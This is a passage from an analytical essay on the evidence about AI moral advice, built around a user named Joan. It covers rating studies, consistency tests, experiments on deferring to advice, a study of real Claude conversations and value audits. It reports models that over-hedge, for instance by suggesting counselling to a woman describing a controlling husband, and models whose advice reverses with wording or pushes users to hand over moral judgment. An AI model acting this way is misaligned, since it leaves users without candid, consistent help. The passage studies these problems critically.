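Much of the best-known evidence for AI's moral competence consists of people's opinions of its advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed a representative sample of 299 US adults moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans, without revealing which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better. But they compared only ten pairs of answers, and undergraduates had written the human ones. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, argues that GPT-4's style drove the result.

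In a 2025 study, Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and Gray made a harder comparison, between advice from GPT-4o and advice by Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Scientific American reported from the preprint that 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's. According to The Decoder, the advice covered 50 dilemmas, and the ratings differed significantly on every quality except nuance.

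Joan can conclude from this that ordinary readers thought GPT-4o's advice was at least as good as a distinguished ethicist's, but not that it was more often right. The raters had no answer key, so they judged whether advice was correct by comparing it with their own views.

If 900 people each had a 60% chance of picking the better advice and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would almost always pick correctly. But if most of them like tidy paragraphs and a warm tone, their mistakes are related, and recruiting more of them doesn't help.

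Other research suggests that people's impressions of an AI adviser depend on more than its advice. According to the University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*, people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones even when the advice was identical. So users can trust an AI too little as well as too much. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites evidence from healthcare that users' willingness to follow an artificial agent's ethical recommendations depends partly on how intelligent it seems, and that a voice can convey intelligence. But an unreliable chatbot could have the same voice as a reliable one.

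People can judge an adviser's quality to some extent. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated either a human or an AI adviser on seven-point scales. They rated the AI's reliability 5.4 when it was helpful and 4.0 when its helpfulness was mixed. The gap was smaller for human advisers, at 4.3 against 3.8. But participants rated the mixed AI more persuasive than the helpful human, at 5.3 against 4.5. The experiment asked about participants' training in physics, logic and probability, so it probably wasn't about moral advice alone. People may notice an adviser's mistakes much more easily in logic than in ethics.

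### Tests on neat and messy cases

Researchers have also tried to test language models' moral competence more directly. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that did so. In 52 (75%), researchers compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowd-workers or experts. Only 28 (41%) examined whether models judged similar cases or repeated questions consistently, and 10 (15%) examined whether the models' judgments were reasonable.

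A high score against a reference standard shows only that a model's answers match the judgments of whoever supplied the standard. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an extreme case, an early system called MedEthEx that learned from one medical ethicist's judgments. It needed a definite answer for every training case, so it couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed. At best, it could predict what its own trainer would have advised, so a patient who trusted it would in effect be trusting an ethicist she had never met.

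Snoswell and colleagues also found that no paper had checked whether a model's stated reasons had actually led to its verdict. This matters to Joan because she would most naturally judge a chatbot by its reasons. If the reasons didn't produce the verdict, excellent reasons in one reply are no sign that the next verdict will be sound.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, object mainly that nearly all tests of AI moral competence use scenarios in which somebody has already picked out the morally relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. They ran two experiments to see how much difference this makes.

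Researchers tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. In the first experiment, each model responded to 12 short scenarios from published research. It had to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach an overall judgment and identify any further information that would help. Members of the public did the same, and the researchers selected the best human response to each scenario. Then 590 other people compared the responses in pairs, without an answer key.

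Four of the models beat the human responses at identifying what was morally relevant, and none did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five tasks. But the differences were modest. The largest was GPT-4o's lead at identifying relevant features, which means that raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios that used less morally loaded language and mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant details. On these scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant facts. Raters would prefer Claude's answer to the human one about 41% of the time. The other three models did about as well as the public. None of the models differed significantly from the public at giving reasons or reaching clear conclusions.

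This suggests Joan should worry more about the chatbot if she sends three rambling pages about the job, the flat, her brother and her father's health than if she sends a neat paragraph. But to write the neat paragraph, she has to decide what is relevant, and that may be what she most needs help with.

The reversal isn't conclusive. The two experiments used different scenarios, human responses and raters, so the human responses may have been better the second time. The researchers also compared the models with the best human response, which is a harder test than comparing them with a typical user. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the raters.

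The second experiment also raises doubts about whether the public can identify moral experts. It included responses from professional philosophers, most of them with doctorates, and raters didn't prefer these to the public's responses on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may be no better at such cases, or they may be better and the raters couldn't tell, as Cholbi would predict. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and the same doubt applies to the raters' judgments of the models.

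Galatolo and colleagues assessed reasoning differently, using openly released models. In their framework, a model must first work out what an abstract value such as loyalty requires in a particular situation, then check the likely consequences of each action against that requirement. Performance varied considerably, and the models had particular trouble with abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible interpretation rather than deducing a conclusion from fixed premises. Answering Joan's question seems to take a lot of this kind of reasoning, because she has to work out what loyalty requires when a paid carer could do most of the practical work.

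Developers have released several generations of models since the ones in these studies, and the newer ones may well be better at picking out what matters in a messy story. Neither the good results nor the bad ones necessarily apply to these newer models. If Joan uses one, she can learn more from the studies about which weaknesses to look for than about how likely the model is to be right.

### Rewording the question

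A user can test an AI without knowing the right answers by checking whether it gives consistent answers to logically equivalent questions, as a reliable adviser should. Suppose Joan asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to take a job, and it says no. A chatbot that tends to say no would also say no if she asked whether it would be all right to take the job, which is the opposite advice.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found stronger biases in models' moral decisions than in people's. Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that pitted self-interest against the good of a group. On the dilemmas, the models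 favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, the models also tended to answer no, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o didn't have this second bias.

The models showed both biases again in the second study, which used reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in the third, which used everyday conflicts from an online forum. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also answer no when asked whether to stay on the call.

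The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The version that developers had trained further for use as a chatbot showed strong biases, while the version without that training did not. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to produce what the company and its users considered good behaviour. He concluded that asking people how much they like a model's responses isn't enough to detect such problems. This is also a reason not to rely on the ratings of GPT-4o and Appiah, since people who see an answer to only one wording can't tell that another wording would have reversed it.

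Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, offers a more charitable interpretation, on which the model's moral judgment stays the same and only its answer shifts. Huang summarises the effect in a formula:

*P* = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*)

*P* can be read as the probability that the model endorses an act, and θ as its underlying leaning for or against the act. The wording shifts the answer up or down by *m*, and *s* reflects how decisive the model is. The function σ converts the result into a probability, so that zero becomes 50%.

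Suppose *m* and *s* are both 1. If the model leans strongly towards an act, with θ at 3, it endorses the act 98% of the time in one wording and 88% in the other, so the wording hardly matters. If it leans only slightly towards the act, with θ at 0.5, the figures are 82% and 38%, and its usual advice reverses. Under this statistical model, reversals occur when θ is closer to zero than *m* is. These are close calls, which people are most likely to ask about. The model may still have consistent values, as Huang's interpretation suggests, but that doesn't help someone who asks only once, because they see the answer to only one wording.

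*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reported in 2023 that ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. Some newer models seem less easily swayed by one irrelevant feature, whether input comes from a user or another AI. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) compared how eight models reacted to input from each source on as many as 78 dilemmas. Seven reacted differently depending on the source, but the difference was about a third as large for GPT-5.4 as for the older GPT-4o, and Qwen-3.7-Max showed no clear difference.

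Joan can run a version of this test herself by asking in one conversation whether she should take the job and in a new one whether she should turn it down. She can also describe the case once as her own and once as a stranger's. If the answers conflict, she has no settled verdict to defer to. If they match, she has ruled out only this inconsistency, since a chatbot that always put careers ahead of parents would also pass.

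## Do people defer to AI moral advice or weigh its reasons?

Joan could reword her question and compare the answers before trusting any of them, or she could act on a single answer. Landes and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK to find out what people do with moral advice from an AI. They used everyday conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others. In one, a person agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

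Participants answered on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the unselfish one). GPT-4o had written the advice beforehand, in four-sentence passages that each argued for one option.

### Whether it matters who gives the advice

In Study 1, 189 people read six dilemmas, each followed by advice. Some were told the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read unselfish advice. The stated source made no significant difference, yet people rated Shields as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, against 51.1 for ChatGPT), and as more trustworthy when his advice was unselfish.

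A sample this small can't establish that the two advisers had equal influence. The estimated difference was only 2 points, but the published figures imply a margin of error of about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice. Landes and colleagues also didn't preregister the study, meaning they didn't publicly commit to an analysis plan in advance. They asked participants for answers only after giving the advice, so they couldn't see who had changed their mind.

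Study 2 was preregistered and collected answers before and after the advice. The 490 participants first answered a dilemma about either the laptop or a used car. They then tried "AdviceAI", which they believed was an experimental system but was actually GPT-4o, instructed to be either very useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant.

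Participants rated the useful version's advice 38 and the useless version's −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma, and participants answered it again. In the researchers' statistical model, selfish advice moved answers by about 18 points whichever version gave it. Unselfish advice moved them by about 6 points when it came from the useful version and 11 when it came from the useless one, a difference that could easily be chance. Afterwards, participants still rated the useless version as less trustworthy and said they would be less willing to follow it.

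These averages probably hide large differences between people. Answers changed by an average of 22 points after selfish advice and 15 after unselfish advice, counting changes in either direction. The standard deviations, which measure how much people differ, were 27 and 23. Since the size of a change can't be less than zero, standard deviations larger than the averages suggest that many people barely changed their answers and a minority changed them a lot.

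### What the reasons add

The results of Study 2 have two possible explanations. Participants may have weighed the reasons in the final advice and found them convincing, in which case AdviceAI's record was irrelevant. Or they may have deferred to AdviceAI because this particular answer looked respectable.

Study 3 was designed to separate these explanations. All 663 participants received selfish advice from the useful version of AdviceAI. One group's advice included the same reasons as before. A second group got only a recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length similar. A third group got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

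The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and the absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. The kind of support explained about 10% of the variation in how far people's answers moved. But the good reasons didn't move people significantly further than the bare recommendation. Across those two groups, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9, which still favoured the unselfish option.

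Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI moral advice, but only when it "seems good enough". On this reading, people check an answer for obvious faults and, if they find none, shift towards it because the AI recommended it. Many people treat AI-written code the same way, checking only that it probably won't go badly wrong. Landes and colleagues think this is a poor way to treat moral advice because it is unlikely to improve someone's understanding of the issue. They are more cautious about the finding that absurd reasons moved people in the opposite direction, because they hadn't predicted it.

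The experiment doesn't show that reasons make no difference, though "seems good enough" is a plausible reading. If the groups were of equal size, the published averages imply that people who saw good reasons moved about 10 points, while those who saw only the recommendation moved about 7. The margin of error on that 3-point gap is roughly 4 points either way, so the reasons may have added nothing or doubled the effect.

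People may also respond to reasons that the advice doesn't mention. Everyone who read the laptop dilemma knew that selling online would bring in another $100. A bare recommendation to sell online might have made some people reconsider the money and give it more weight. They would then have changed their answers for their own reason rather than deferring to the AI. Stated reasons might add much more in a case like Joan's, where the chatbot could point out something she hadn't considered, such as how little her father expects of her brother.

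Studies 2 and 3 also leave some combinations untested:

| AdviceAI's earlier advice | Good reasons | No reasons | Absurd reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | People moved towards the advice | People moved towards the advice | People moved away from the advice |
| Useless | People moved towards the advice | Not tested | Not tested |

People may follow advice when either the adviser or the reasons look good, and ignore it when neither does. That would explain why they followed the useless AdviceAI when it gave good reasons, and the useful one when it gave none. This would be fairly sensible, and less worrying than accepting any advice without an obvious fault. To rule it out, researchers would need to test whether people still followed the useless version when it gave no reasons.

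### Advice as an escape from a dilemma

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found in *The moral authority of ChatGPT* that ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influenced people who knew it came from a chatbot. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% of participants said the advice hadn't influenced them, but participants' answers tended to agree with the advice they read.

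In *Justification optional* (2026), the same researchers report a larger, preregistered experiment with 1,269 people. Each participant considered one dilemma about sacrificing a life to save others, and saw advice either on its own or with a short argument. Some believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a human moral adviser. People accepted advice without an argument as readily as advice with one, whichever adviser they thought had given it. This supports the main result of Landes and colleagues' third study, using a different kind of dilemma. But it doesn't fill the gaps in the table, because these participants hadn't seen the chatbot give useless advice.

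Krügel and colleagues doubt that people follow a chatbot because they see it as a moral authority. In an earlier version of the article, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), they call it a "stochastic parrot", meaning a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. If people need neither authority nor arguments to follow advice, they may follow it because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma, the researchers suggest. Human advice seemed to have the same effect, so they don't think chatbots create this problem. But chatbots may make it worse, because they make advice on almost anything easy to get.

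This differs from the "seems good enough" explanation, that people defer mainly to save effort. Joan has already spent weeks on her decision, so she is hardly trying to avoid thinking about it. She may well want to stop feeling torn, and a verdict from almost anyone might help her do that.

If advice works mainly as an escape, it should have the most influence on people who feel torn. The participants in Landes and colleagues' third study weren't torn on average, since they leaned towards the unselfish option before they saw any advice. Some of them may have treated the selfish advice as permission to take the money, which is somewhat different from an escape. The absurd reasons also count against a simple version of the escape explanation, because a recommendation offers a way out even when the reasons for it are nonsense about laptops. Perhaps people need an escape they can take seriously.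 Researchers could test this by giving some participants a recommendation that they knew came from a coin toss. If people followed the coin as readily as the chatbot, that would suggest they just want a decision, whatever its source.

### What people say about AI advisers

People say they trust human moral advisers more than AI ones. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report four preregistered studies with a total of 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 participants saw either human or AI advisers respond to dilemmas about sacrificing one person for the greater good. Some of the advice was utilitarian, meaning it aimed for the best overall consequences even if that meant harming someone.

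People distrusted AI advisers most when the advice was utilitarian, though they also disliked such advice from humans. They expected an AI to be utilitarian before they knew what it would recommend. Even when they agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it more often in future than they would with a human.

These results are compatible with the finding that AI and human advice have similar influence, because Myers and Everett studied what people thought of the advisers, not how much the advice changed their answers. Landes and colleagues measured both in their first study. People rated the philosopher more highly but did not detectably follow his advice more.

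So stated distrust of AI may protect people less than one would expect. Most participants in Landes and colleagues' third study said that the AI hadn't affected their answers. Those who saw good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, though their answers hadn't moved significantly further. But distrust could still affect who asks for advice, because the experimenters gave advice to everyone in these studies, whereas in ordinary life someone who distrusts chatbots can choose not to consult one.

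*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) also found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advice across four studies. In the third, participants received advice from both at once. When the two conflicted, participants went by the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, not by who gave it. In the fourth, participants decided before seeing any advice. They were considerably less likely to keep their decision if the advice opposed it, and those who changed their decision tended to have found the advice helpful.

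That last result appears to conflict with Landes and colleagues' view that people's opinions of advice have little or no effect on its influence once it reaches a minimal standard. People may be responding to how good the advice seems, or they may call it helpful because they have just changed their minds. Wolff himself thinks that people use moral advice mainly to save effort, whether it comes from an AI or a human.

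### Moral verdicts in real conversations

In these experiments, people gave opinions about invented dilemmas and had nothing at stake. Sharma and colleagues instead studied 1.5 million real conversations between consumer users and Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest.

One of the things they rated was "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when a user hands moral judgments over to the AI. The rates below come from Anthropic's own summary of the study:

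| Level | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly relies on the AI to judge right and wrong | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgment | About 1 in 2,100 |

The moderate and severe levels together made up 7,883 conversations, or about half of one percent. That share is low partly because many people use Claude for work such as programming. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds the researchers studied. The other two kinds concern false beliefs and actions that don't fit the user's values.

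In nearly all of the 7,883 conversations, users asked for verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong", so they generally weren't passive targets of persuasion. They rarely pushed back against the answers. Claude most often judged somebody's character, for example by calling a partner toxic or manipulative, but it also commonly told users what to do.

Sharma and colleagues measure potential because they usually can't tell from a transcript what a person values. They count conversations that could lead someone to adopt judgments that aren't really her own. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands her illness, which creates a potential for harm even if the doctor always acts in her interest. Similarly, if Joan regularly asked Claude for moral verdicts, her conversation could count as having moderate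 potential even if every verdict matched her own values.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as expressions of regret. In the December sample, they found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and distorted beliefs about reality in 0.048%, but no clear case of distorted value judgments. Finding none is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. If Joan gradually came to rank her career above her family because of Claude's advice, she might never notice, or she might notice and not go back to tell Claude.

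People seem to like these conversations at the time. In a separate sample that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that someone's value judgments or actions had actually gone against their own values, which isn't surprising because those signs often include regret.

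People can also accept a verdict without deferring to it. Someone who describes a quarrel and asks "am I wrong?" usually has an opinion already, and a chatbot that tells her she is right may not change it. Some of the thumbs-up ratings could also come from people liking to hear that they are right. To show that she deferred, we would need to know whether she would have changed her mind if the chatbot had disagreed. So the study is good evidence that people ask AI for moral verdicts and accept them, but it doesn't show how often those verdicts replace their own judgment.

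The rates are also approximate and may not apply to other chatbots. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow someone like Joan from one conversation to the next, and they usually couldn't see what she did afterwards. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as close enough.

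### What this means for the dispute over deference

Optimists can justify Joan's deference only if she has good grounds for trusting the chatbot's moral judgment. In Landes and colleagues' second study, participants who used the useless version of AdviceAI had just seen it give advice they knew was terrible, yet they shifted their views about as far as those who used the good version. To the extent that they were relying on AdviceAI's word, they lacked the justification that optimists require. If they were responding to its reasons instead, they weren't deferring and didn't need that justification.

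Non-reductionists about testimony ask for less. They think we can trust what we are told by default, which sounds rather like accepting advice that seems good enough. But if an adviser recommends dealing with lazy colleagues through interpretive dance, that is a reason to doubt its next answer too. The participants seem to have looked for warning signs in the advice in front of them and ignored those in the adviser's earlier answers. So even if non-reductionism applies to chatbots, it wouldn't excuse relying on the useless AdviceAI's word.

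The optimists' claim is about when people should defer, not when they do, so none of this refutes it. But it does affect how far their argument applies to actual users. Joan might have excellent evidence that a chatbot is reliable and still accept its verdict only because it read well. Her evidence would justify deferring, but it wouldn't be why she deferred, and she would have followed an unreliable chatbot that wrote as well just as readily.

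The findings also raise a problem for applying Dular's argument to AI. She argues that social status affects whom people see as reliable, which helps to explain who defers to whom. But if perceived reliability has little effect on how much advice influences people, status can't have much influence through perceived reliability, at least once they have read the advice. Landes and colleagues' first study is a small test of this, since one adviser was a philosopher with a PhD, who has fairly high status. People thought him more reliable than ChatGPT but didn't detectably follow his advice more. Wolff found that people were more likely to accept a human's advice when they felt similar to the adviser. This doesn't look like deference to status, although an adviser who is similar to a privileged participant may also have high status.

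Status could still affect who consults a chatbot at all, which experiments that give everyone advice can't detect. It might also work through self-doubt, the other half of Dular's account. Landes and colleagues' main analyses compare kinds of advice and adviser, not participants by prior confidence or social position, so they can't show whether the people whose judgments shifted most were those whose opinions others tend to dismiss.

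Their data are public, so someone could check whether people who started near the middle of the slider moved further. Starting position is a crude measure of doubt, though, because a person can also choose the middle when she is quite sure that both options are equally good. To test Dular's account properly, researchers would need to record people's social position and how confident they were before they saw any advice. They could then check whether lower-status people were less confident, and whether less confident people moved further.

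Sharma and colleagues found some evidence that perceived authority does matter in real use. When users treated Claude as an authority, their conversations were more likely to show distortion potential and signs of actual harm. But the same AI model rated both authority and distortion from the same transcript, and the two categories overlap. The researchers' examples include "You know better than me" for treating Claude as an authority and "I only trust your ethical guidance" for severe value judgment distortion potential. A user who talks like this could easily fall into both categories, so the two would be correlated even if seeing Claude as an authority had no effect on how much people deferred.

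They found a similar pattern for vulnerable users, such as people who were isolated or in crisis. But vulnerability isn't the same as low status. A wealthy lawyer in a bitter divorce might count as vulnerable, while a cleaner whose employer has dismissed her moral opinions for years might not.

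## Whose values AI moral advice expresses

When people shift towards a chatbot's verdict, as many did in these experiments, they also shift towards the values it expresses. Joan's chatbot told her that taking the job wouldn't be wrong, which gives her career more weight than her father would give it. The chatbot could answer this way even if its developer never decided that careers come before parents.

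### How values get into the advice

A language model first picks up attitudes from its training text. If most writers who discuss jobs abroad and ageing parents think grown children should live their own lives, the model's answer to Joan's question will tend to reflect that view. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) suggests that written advice favours this view especially strongly because so much of it comes from self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts.

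Developers then train the model to be a helpful assistant. They commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model to give more answers like the ones these raters prefer. Raters who value independence may find an answer more helpful if it tells Joan to follow her ambitions. Developers may also write principles and train the model to follow them. Even a principle that doesn't mention parents, such as respecting the user's autonomy, could affect the advice Joan gets if the model applies it by giving her wishes more weight than her family's.

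The user's message affects the advice too. Joan might write that her family is guilt-tripping her, or that she would be abandoning her father. She might mention her country, or reveal it by the language she writes in. Each detail gives the model a clue about what sort of answer to produce.

Researchers can't yet say how much each source contributes. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Anthropic's written principles help explain why Claude's advice is individualist, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave equally individualist advice in the same study. Cheung and colleagues traced two biases to a model's later training, but neither was a view about families.

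### How a 60–40 split becomes one answer

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the reply that Joan may go, and 40% prefer the reply that she should stay. If the model always gives the majority's preferred reply, the raters' divided opinion looks unanimous to users.

The usual training method can do this even though it starts by recording the disagreement accurately. Developers fit a scoring system to the raters' choices, so that the difference between two replies' scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other:

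*P*(raters prefer "go") = σ(*r*<sub>go</sub> − *r*<sub>stay</sub>)

Here *r* is a reply's score and σ again turns a number into a probability. A 60% preference corresponds to a difference of about 0.41. The developers then train the model to give high-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from how it answered before. If the model began equally likely to give either reply, and the training works perfectly, the odds that it says "go" become

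(0.6 / 0.4)<sup>1/β</sup>

where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the model says "go" 60% of the time. When β is 0.5, it does so 69% of the time, and when β is 0.1, about 98%. Real training is messier than this, but the formula shows how a weak preference among raters can become a nearly fixed answer. A system that always picks the model's likeliest answer would turn even a 60–40 lean into 100–0.

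A human adviser also gives Joan only one answer. But if a thousand people in her position each asked an aunt, and the aunts were divided as the raters are, about 400 people would be told they should stay. If all thousand asked the same model, they would all get the majority view among the raters, who may not resemble the population of Joan's country or any other.

### Divided people and less divided models

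In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models and found that their scores on a standard morality questionnaire didn't match the advice they gave on realistic dilemmas. Examining a model's advice is therefore a better way to learn its values than giving it a questionnaire.

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the moral judgments of ten models with those of people on a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments. For each dilemma, they asked a model for a judgment as many times as people had given one, then compared the shares of judgments that found the act acceptable. If 70% of people found an act acceptable and the model did so in 95% of its answers, the gap would be 25 percentage points.

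The average gap was 25 points for the GPT models, 28 for the Claude models, and 22 for the pooled answers of all the models. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the gap rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the pooled answers, and even the best models often kept to one judgment.

Some of this increase is arithmetic. A model that always gives the majority's verdict will be 5 points off when people split 95–5 and 45 points off when they split 55–45. A gap of 34 points therefore suggests that the GPT models strongly favored one answer in divided cases without always giving it, but it doesn't show whether that answer was the majority's.

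The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in both sets of reasons into 60 types. The ten most common types in each set made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, so the models were mostly repeating values that were already popular with people. Autonomy came first on both lists, with 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Style may explain part of the difference, since a model might use the word "autonomy" where a forum user would make the same point in her own words.

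This is the best evidence among these studies that AI advice expresses majority values. But the majority here is the users of one English-language forum, who are comfortable describing their private quarrels to strangers.

### Growth and connection

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, studied which values models favour when values conflict. They took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and they grouped these values into four families: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection.

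GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to choose one option in each dilemma, without explaining. Each family of values was scored on how often a model chose it over each of the other three, averaged across the three comparisons. All three models favoured connection least, and favoured growth over security. Growth and achievement scored about the same. Swapping the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so the result doesn't just reflect a habit of picking the first option.

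Joan's dilemma fits this scheme quite well, with growth on one side and connection on the other. The result suggests that a model forced to choose would be more likely to advise her to go abroad than one would expect from how it treats other values. But it doesn't show that the model would be wrong, or even unusual. People who write to a forum about a friendship are often having trouble with it, and many sensible readers might also advise them to put their own growth first. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the models' choices with human ones, so their study supports a claim about the models' default values but leaves open whether most people, or the powerful, would choose differently.

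### A forum that is readier to say "leave"

van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, does compare models with people, and finds that the models are the more cautious ones. The study covers 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice. Four small, cheap models replied to each post without further instructions, and van Nuenen compared their replies with the highest-voted suitable comment.

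One measure is the number of words about leaving, such as "divorce" and "walk away", as a share of all words about leaving or staying. Words about staying include "forgive" and "communicate". The study also identifies 153 posts, mostly about abuse, infidelity or danger, where at least 70% of the comments used the language of leaving.

| Source of advice | Leaving share, all posts | Leaving share, 153 high-consensus posts |
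|---|---|---|
| Top-voted comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

In one post, a woman says her husband monitors her phone and times her trips to the grocery store. The top comment tells her she doesn't need his permission to live her life and should plan her exit. GPT-4.1-nano calls her frustration understandable and suggests couples counselling. The models used terms like "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters did, so van Nuenen thinks the models recognise the harm but avoid telling people to act on it.

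He also argues that the models are equally cautious however clear the case is, but the table doesn't quite support that. All four models used more of the language of leaving on the high-consensus posts, and on average their share was about half the commenters' share in both columns. The absolute gap between models and commenters widened, but selecting posts for comments full of the language of leaving would itself raise the human figure.

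Still, van Nuenen's study counts against the idea that models simply repeat the majority view. Models agreed closely with people on high-consensus cases in Russo and colleagues' study, but not in van Nuenen's. The most likely reason is that Russo and colleagues asked for a verdict on what someone had done, while van Nuenen looked at what models' open-ended replies encouraged people to do. A model can give the verdict that the husband is in the wrong and still recommend counselling in an open-ended reply.

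This forum's majority is also unusual, because the voting system rewards blunt comments. The study does support the claim that the models favor sympathy, caution, and talking things through by default. Van Nuenen suggests that companies' wish to avoid risk may explain these defaults, although his design can't separate safety training from other causes. When he asked the models to reply as a forum member would, the gap in advice to leave shrank by 38%, so some of the caution is a default that a prompt can change. If companies do cause the caution, it serves a powerful group's interests but doesn't necessarily express that group's values, since an executive who sells a cautious chatbot may give her own friends very blunt advice.

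### Advice for people in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata's audit put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, which is very close to Joan's, an eldest child has a career opportunity in another country, but the parents are ageing and need support, the younger siblings can't manage alone, and the community says it is the eldest's duty to stay.

The audit varied the language of the question and whether it included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). The audit then subtracted a figure from an international survey for how individualist people in that country are.

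On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey figures, by 0.43, and the audit suggests the models were relying on an outdated stereotype of Japan. The gap also varied by topic, reaching 1.85 on whether a woman should keep her career after marriage but turning slightly negative when someone wanted to challenge a manager.

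However, there are serious doubts about the survey figures. For the dilemma about the eldest child, the audit uses question Q31, which it describes as being about obedience. In the catalogue of the World Values Survey (2023), Q31 is about whether men make better business executives than women. Several of the country figures are also exactly 1.00 or 5.00. The audit explains these as national averages at the end of the scale, but that would require everyone surveyed in a country to give the same extreme answer. The sizes of the gaps therefore aren't reliable, and for Joan's dilemma even the direction is uncertain.

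The scores before the subtraction are more useful. Across the ten dilemmas, advice for American users averaged 4.23 and advice for Indian users about 3.0, which the scale defines as balanced. Averages for the other eight countries fell between about 3.7 and 4.2. So the models leaned towards individualism for users from nearly every country, but adapted their advice to the user. The judges' scores may exaggerate this adaptation, because the judges were also language models and their input included each user's country.

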